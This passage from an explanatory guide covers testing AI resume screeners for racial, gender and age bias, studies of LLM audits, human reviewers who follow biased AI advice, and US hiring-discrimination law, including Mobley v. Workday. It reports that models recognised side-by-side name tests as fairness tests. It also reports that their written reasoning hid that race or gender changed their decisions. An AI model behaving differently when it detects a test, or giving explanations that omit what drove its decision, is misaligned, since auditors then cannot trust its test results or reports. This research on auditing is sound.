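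Some of the low ratios could be due to chance. GPT-4o's 0.774 has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.80. The lowest ratio among 14 combined groups will also tend to be low even if a model treats them all alike. Llama 3.1's lowest ratio by race, 0.667 with a margin of 0.082, is harder to attribute to chance because even the top of its range is below 0.80.

The lenient cutoff matters more, because gaps between groups usually widen as the cutoff rises. GPT-4o selected about 68% of candidates, while most employers advance far fewer. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, GPT-4o's ratio of 0.860 for Black candidates would fall to about 0.55 at a cutoff that advances 10% of the group selected most often. Match Score's ratio of 0.957 for Asian candidates would fall to about 0.87.

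Eightfold concludes that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Match Score did better on both here, but the study doesn't report the impact ratio of the employers' own decisions. If employers interviewed and hired from each group at similar rates, a model trained on hiring data could reach near-parity by copying those decisions. The study also doesn't give recall by group or say whether recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings before making the decisions used as labels. If they had, some of its lead in AUC is circular. The results are a good reason for employers to test general models for racial gaps, but a weaker reason to buy Match Score.

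### One supplier, many employers

An employer's own records can't show how its applicants fare at other employers that use screening software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this using data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had no veto over the findings.

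For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model either recommends an applicant or doesn't, and the researchers treat not being recommended as a rejection.

Pymetrics had pooled its results across employers and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, with a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants. They then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

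| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

At those positions, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more if they had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group. Gaps between men and women were rare.

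Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps between groups, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a model picks 40 of 100 Black and 20 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.50 in each job but 1.00 when the jobs are pooled. An employer should ask its supplier for the figures on its own jobs, and should combine hiring rounds only when they are for the same job.

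The models never saw names or resumes. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guesses behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game has players pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk, which may look different in someone who has been poor. She added that the study has no causal evidence. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

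The figures have other limits. About 60% of applicants did not declare their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule doesn't apply. The groups may also have differed in how well they suited the jobs they applied for, which Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of. They note that adverse impact can justify an investigation without showing that an employer broke the law.

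The second finding is that the same people tend to be rejected repeatedly. Of applicants to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions were independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, that share would be about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is only about 21 people. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor session can count against them at several employers.

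The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections may therefore come from relying on one supplier.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's designers made the invented resumes equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weaker applicants will be rejected more often even if every employer decides independently. Suppose half of applicants have a 22% chance of rejection each time they apply and the other half have a 62% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but 7.5% of applicants would be rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the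 people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if employers take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, a shared ranking changes who goes without a job but not how many people do, because the number of jobs is the same as with separate rankings. The paper accepts that a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a given group than many algorithms are, but argues that many different algorithms can still exclude the group in other ways.

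The argument fits hiring better than screening. An applicant who scores below a fixed pass mark still fails when stronger candidates take other jobs, so the same person can fail at every employer that uses the mark. Applying more widely does help. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who tried jobs related to their earlier choices needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

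Language models could produce the same pattern in resume screening, since different models often rank resumes in nearly the same order. An employer can't see whom its competitors rejected. But if it regularly lets a random sample of applicants past the screener, as Bana recommends, a recruiter will read applications from some people the same software has rejected elsewhere.

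## Change only the name: controlled tests for discrimination

Suppose a screener advances 30% of male applicants and 22.5% of female applicants. The hiring records can't show whether the screener reacts to sex or the women had fewer of the qualifications it looks for, but a controlled test can. The employer copies each resume, changes only a detail that signals the applicant's group, such as the first name, and runs both copies through the screener. Since the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference in the results must come from the changed detail.

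Social scientists call this kind of test a correspondence experiment, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback study is the best-known example with human recruiters. Running one on software costs much less. Suppose an employer makes two copies of 200 old applications, one with a typically White name and one with a typically Black name. The screener makes the same decision on both copies in 186 cases. In the other 14, it advances ten applicants only under the White name and four only under the Black name. The gap is (10 − 4)/200, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only those 14 pairs, gives an 18% chance of a split at least this uneven if names made no difference.

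Detecting small gaps therefore takes many pairs. If the decisions differ in 6% of pairs, a test needs about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap.

### What a name test misses

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but White applicants were more likely to get at least a 4. The researchers could not tell from these figures whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications, so they made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes.

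They also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications and had the model rate them again. The gaps between groups hardly changed, and models could still accurately guess the applicants' race and gender. A screener that deletes names would pass a name test perfectly but could still disadvantage women through proxies such as career gaps, so an employer also needs the impact ratio from its real applicants.

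### Two early studies with opposite results

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 resumes, compared the resumes with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and counted those most similar to each description as selected. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of cases and female names in 11.1%. Black male names did worse than those of other groups in up to 100% of cases.

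A "case" here appears to be one statistical test, not one pair of applicants. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests, and the two percentages correspond to 23 and 3 of them. The percentages measure how consistent the preference was across tests, but not how large it was.

The preference also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, one set used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. Matching the names by frequency differently could change which race the models favoured in most cases. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for common names.

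By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers supplied only resumes, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

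### How to signal a group

An auditor can signal race or gender with a name, an affiliation or a plain label such as "Female". Names are realistic but ambiguous, because they also suggest social class. Labels are clear but less realistic, because few applicants state their race on a resume. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, found that removing an explicit gender field reduced but did not eliminate the gap between men and women, probably because the names still indicated gender.

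Affiliations fall somewhere between the two. Castleman and colleagues used awards from professional associations that serve particular groups. An award is also an achievement, so the other copy of the resume needs an equivalent award.

A third copy with no name can show whether having any name changes the score, which a comparison between two names can't. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model gave an underqualified resume lower scores under Black, Hispanic and White names than with no name. A Claude model gave a well-qualified human resources resume higher scores under both male and female names than with no name. An employer that removes names from only some applications could therefore create score differences unrelated to race or gender.

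### One resume at a time, or side by side

Models can easily recognise a name test when they see the copies together. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models the same profile under four names and asked them to rank the candidates, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers later asked the models an open question about the purpose of such a request, and 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test.

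Those ties don't show how a model would treat real applicants, who never have identical resumes. Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed resumes of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. With these resumes, only 2% of open answers mentioned a fairness test.

The rotation is easy to get wrong. In one side test, new wording seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points relative to White candidates' scores. But the researchers had paired the two groups with different resumes, and when they compared scores on the same resumes, the effect was only 0.01 points.

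If the screener has to choose between two equal candidates from different groups, it should choose each group about half the time. Castleman and colleagues found that, for software engineering jobs, some models chose Black candidates and women more than half the time.

### Add the company to the prompt

A model can pass a name test with a simple prompt but fail it with the prompt an employer uses. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on about 110 real information technology resumes with the names changed. All the prompts in its main results told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

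The researchers then added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

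Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gap, but deleting it made little difference. The anti-discrimination instructions may have contributed, since every prompt included them. The prompts also mostly lacked a detailed job description, which real screening would include.

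The models' written explanations did not reveal the problem. The researchers searched them for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o review them, but neither check found any. They also looked closely at 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added alumni network membership to anonymous resumes, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

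Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing the model's internal calculations. They averaged its internal activity separately over texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference as a "race direction". During screening, they shifted the model's internal activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction, and they did the same for gender. Gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer can't use this method on a model it reaches only through a supplier's website, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

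### Audits of newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite invented candidates to a phone screen for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. They tested gender the same way on 13 of the models. The table shows the favoured group and the gap in percentage points for seven of these models.

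| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White, 2.1 | Men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | Not significant | Women, 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black, 0.6 | Women, 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black, 3.0 | Women, 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black, 1.0 | Women, 2.1 |
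| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black, 1.6 | Women, 0.7 |

No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Most of the gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku selected so few candidates that its 5.8-point gap in favour of women gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

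Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's racial gap of 2.1 points is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment at 108 large US companies. That comparison is misleading because GPT-3.5 approved nearly every applicant, so its gap meant only about 2% more approvals for White names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of 3.2 points meant that White names received 50% more callbacks.

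A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave the two names different decisions in 2,803 pairs, about one in nine. But 1,382 of these favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, so the overall gap was only 0.16 percentage points. Some of the differences may be random, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs with the same name to check this.

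Vohra and Ravikiran found even less evidence of discrimination in the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared candidates whose names signalled different races and genders in hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, and the 95% interval rules out a gap much above 0.5 points. The study used only 12 base resumes and short prompts without company details, so its results don't show that the same models would pass Karvonen and Marks's test.

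### Why the direction differs

The usual explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A model trained only on ordinary text may copy the prejudices in that text, and post-training may overcorrect for them. Gaebler and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), and Gao and colleagues think it fits the reversal between 2023 and 2024.

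But that reversal rests on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates, so a model's age alone can't explain the direction of the bias. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. One also asked for ratings of long teaching applications, while the other asked for yes-or-no answers on short profiles.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models 1.1 to 1.5 points more likely to choose Black and female candidates on average. Most of the shift towards Black candidates came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose gaps of about 7 points against Black candidates nearly disappeared. Across the other eight models, the average shift was close to zero. Post-training can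 remove a racial bias, but it did not push most of these models towards favouring Black candidates.

The job advertisement can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models with candidates labelled by gender or race. Women received lower scores for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. In the main gender test, the job titles changed along with the adjectives, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the adjectives may not explain all of that effect. The explicit labels were the main cause of the differences, so these results are a poor guide to resumes where only the name suggests gender or race.

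An employer therefore can't predict which group a model will favour from the model's name or release date. The employer has to run the test with its own prompt, job advertisement and output format, and repeat it when any of them changes.

### Small average gaps, different standards

A model can give two groups the same average score but judge their qualifications differently. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested for this at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of traits such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation. The names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every profile out of ten for each of 16 projects, which made 172,800 pairs of profile and project.

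Giving a candidate a female or Arabic name changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points, while having too little experience lowered it by 2.25. But an Arab man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points below an otherwise identical European man. When both had too little experience, the Arab man scored 0.045 points higher because his penalty was 0.071 points smaller. Arab men also lost more points than European men for having no reputation on the site. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

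The effects are too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. A difference of 0.07 points would rarely change who gets a job unless two candidates were almost tied. But name and education mattered more when the model ranked profiles side by side, so an employer that uses rankings should test them separately. It should also compare strong and weak resumes separately.

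### Age and disability

Age bias is more consistent across models than racial bias. Bone and colleagues had their ten models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They changed one candidate's graduation date to suggest someone under 35 or over 45, and ran each comparison 20 times, putting each candidate first in half the runs. After post-training, all ten models chose the older version 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less often.

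Post-training made the age bias worse in eight of the ten models. In the one model family where the researchers could examine intermediate versions, the bias grew during the stage when the model learned from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications, so an employer who used an earlier version to reduce the bias would get a model that is worse at choosing qualified candidates.

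Candidates over 45 were also more likely to be passed over by almost all the models. At least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate in 20.1% of comparisons for the older group, compared with 14.5% for the younger group.

If a resume lists the same jobs but an earlier graduation date, it may suggest missing years or a slow career besides age, and these may explain some of the penalty. The models were also fairly small, and the candidates were structured profiles instead of full resumes. An employer can test its own screener by changing the graduation date and adding ordinary earlier jobs to fill the extra years.

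There is much less evidence on disability, partly because no name signals it. Wilson and Caliskan describe a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked resumes with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. This is worrying because an award should normally help a candidate, but the model is old. An employer could test for the same problem by adding a disability leadership award to one copy of a resume and a general leadership award to the other.

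### Do human reviewers correct the bias?

Many employers rely on a person to catch the screener's mistakes. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. In it, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and names and affinity groups signalled their race. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how strongly its recommendations favoured one race.

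According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HRD reports that when the AI was moderately biased in either direction, participants followed its bias. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90% of the time.

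Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. Recruiters may resist more when the AI recommends someone who is visibly weaker. In the Ghana experiment, for example, staff usually kept their own grade when it differed from GPT-4's. But applicants close to a cutoff are often about equally good, and a biased recommendation can easily affect which of them is chosen.

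A reviewer also sees each applicant under only one name. If the screener rejects Jamal and gives a plausible reason, the reviewer can't know whether it would have accepted the same resume from Greg. The employer can measure how the recommendations affect recruiters' choices by showing them to a random half of its recruiters and comparing whom the two halves choose from the same applications.

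## Meet the legal requirements

No US federal law requires an employer to test an AI screener before using it. Test results matter most when rejected applicants sue, because either side can use them as evidence. New York City does require a published audit, and the European Union will require suppliers to test screening products before selling them.

### How a disparate-impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes one group. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a rule requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if the business needs it.

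The applicant has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. The impact ratio and the significance test are evidence of the disparity. The four-fifths rule guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, many of whom give more weight to statistical significance.

A fair result at the end of hiring doesn't excuse an unfair screen. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence against claims by candidates who had failed the test. An employer should therefore calculate impact ratios for the screener alone as well as for its final hires.

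Once the applicant shows a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

An employer's own evaluation can reveal a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the employer tests two prompts, and with each one the AI selects 60% of the applicants whom recruiters interviewed. The women's impact ratio is 0.75 with the first prompt and 0.92 with the second. If the employer keeps the first prompt, the applicants' lawyers will ask why in any lawsuit, so it should write down its reasons when it chooses.

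The law on age is easier on employers. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a better alternative existed.

### What counts as validation

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have been in effect since 1978, according to Felhaber Larson's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. Under them, an employer can use three kinds of study to show that a procedure is job-related. A criterion-related study shows that people with higher scores do important parts of the job better. A content study shows that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a trait, such as numerical reasoning, and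 that the job depends on it.

Showing that a screening tool agrees with past shortlists would almost certainly not satisfy the Guidelines. They allow an employer to measure performance by output, supervisors' ratings or success in training, but a shortlist records only what recruiters expected of people who had not yet done the job. The Guidelines also do not accept a product's reputation, its seller's promotional literature or its users' testimonials as substitutes for evidence.

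Even supervisors' judgments of current workers can fail to validate a hiring test. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests with a study that compared workers' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The supervisors had picked the better worker in each pair without clear criteria, and the Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what they had considered.

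Undefined criteria such as "fit" have the same weakness. The Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that applicants and employees can challenge subjective judgments for disparate impact, just as they can challenge tests. An employer that can't say what it means by fit will struggle to show that the job requires it. If its recruiters agree on fit barely more often than they would by chance, the applicants' lawyers can use that as evidence too.

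The Guidelines also rule out content studies for traits such as personality, common sense and leadership. An employer that scores resumes for "passion" would therefore probably need evidence that high scorers do the job better. It could more easily defend a narrow criterion, such as a year's experience teaching adults, by linking it to a task in the job description.

Small employers seldom hire enough people for a criterion-related study. Under the Guidelines, they can rely on a study by a supplier or another employer if the jobs involve substantially the same work. They should therefore ask suppliers for evidence about job performance.

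### Federal enforcement since April 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close by 30 September 2025 any pending charges that relied only on disparate impact.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". Its opinion would make cases much harder for applicants to win. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and the law would presume that aptitude tests and background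 checks are job-related. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office called the Guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible".

The opinion doesn't protect employers from private lawsuits. It binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and SHRM notes that courts must still follow Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. Plaintiffs can also still bring claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect court challenges that use the opinion's arguments.

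The EEOC's proposal to withdraw the Guidelines had reached the White House by October 2026. The Guidelines stay in effect unless the withdrawal becomes final, and even then decisions such as *Albemarle* would stand. The agency has also voted to propose ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, applicants would have less data to show a disparity.

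### Should a low impact ratio lead to liability?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. If unequal results alone put an employer at legal risk, its safest response is to equalise the results, which may mean choosing people by race. Groups can also differ in their schooling or in which jobs they apply for, which the employer doesn't control. In small pools, the ratio of two groups' selection rates often falls below 0.80 by chance.

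Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that a low ratio doesn't decide a case, because an employer wins if it shows that the practice is job-related and nobody identifies a less discriminatory alternative. They also argue that rejected applicants can rarely prove intent, since they see neither the employer's deliberations nor other people's applications. AI makes this argument stronger. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down resumes containing the word "women's", though nobody at the company is known to have programmed it to do so. A law that required signs of intent might give the women the tool rejected no remedy.

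Small samples justify requiring a significant disparity, as courts already do, but they are a weak reason to ignore large and consistent gaps. The worry about quotas is more serious because an employer can raise a ratio much faster than it can complete a validation study. Title VII already forbids the crudest method, adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race or sex. An employer that finds a low ratio should look for a criterion it can drop or improve for everyone.

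### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main US case testing these rules on AI screening is against Workday, a supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company on 21 February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026).

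The number of rejections proves little by itself. If every job had 250 equally good applicants and one was hired, about two-thirds of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, Workday's customers made more than 27 million offers on more than 356 million applications in 2024. At that average rate, fewer than one in 2,000 people would be rejected 100 times in a row. Mobley's chances varied with the jobs he applied for, so the case depends on how whole groups of applicants fared.

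Workday doesn't employ the people its customers hire, so the court first had to decide whether the law covered it. In January 2024 the court dismissed the complaint because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. On 12 July 2024 the court found this plausible and ruled that a supplier can be liable when employers delegate their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

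According to Mondaq, the July ruling distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no responsibility. Strydom (2026) adds in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the agent theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria an employer chose. An employer that rejects everyone without a degree must therefore defend that rule on its own.

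On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were, in the words of the claim, "denied employment recommendations". Lin explained in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage. She found that the whole group shared the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40.

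Workday replied that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares a resume with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. She reasoned that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. An employer therefore can't assume that keeping a human reviewer exempts its screener from discrimination law.

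In March 2026, Lin ruled that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, as HR Dive (2026) reported. The 7th and 11th Circuit appeals courts have ruled that they cannot, so the same claim would fail in Chicago or Atlanta. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed further claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's employment discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs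 had added it without permission.

Workday denies all the claims. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

The plaintiffs can't see those tests. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* advises other companies to arrange their testing in the same way. But an employer generally can't keep a test secret and also rely on its results as a defence. Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

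The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that no evidence shows its AI scored most of those people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

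Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most applications are unsuccessful with or without them. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with the feature on and off. The plaintiffs can't yet make that comparison because, according to Workday, the data they obtained don't include ages.

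### Other lawsuits

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns secrecy more than bias. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered information about applicants from unverified outside sources, without the applicants' knowledge or consent, and used it to rank their "likelihood of success". *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background and credit reports. That law gives people the right to see and dispute reports about them, so a win for the plaintiffs could let applicants check their scores for errors.

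In August 2025, Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan. His case is closer to Mobley's, but the defendant is the employer. He alleges that Sirius XM's screening software rejected him for about 150 jobs by relying on proxies for race, such as postcodes and schools.

### City, state and foreign rules

None of the rules below sets a minimum F1 or requires agreement with past decisions.

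| Place | What to measure | Who measures it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both combined | An independent auditor, every year | The public |
| California | No fixed measure under discrimination law, but bias tests can be evidence | The employer or supplier | The state agency or a court, in a dispute |
| Illinois | No fixed measure, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | The employer, if it chooses | The state agency or a court, in a dispute |
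| Colorado, under the act passed in 2024 | Risks of discrimination, in an annual impact assessment | The employer | The attorney general, on request |
| EU, from December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and bias in the data | Mainly the supplier | Regulators, with accuracy figures also going to the employer |
| UK | Risks to applicants, including bias and inaccuracy | The employer, with the supplier's help | The data protection regulator, on request |

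New York City has enforced its bias-audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. For a screener that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law has no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.50, meaning one group scores above the median half as often as another, and keep using the product, though this would risk a lawsuit under other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or whether the screener picks good workers.

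Civil penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the city had found one. Earlier, researchers led by Lucas Wright searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

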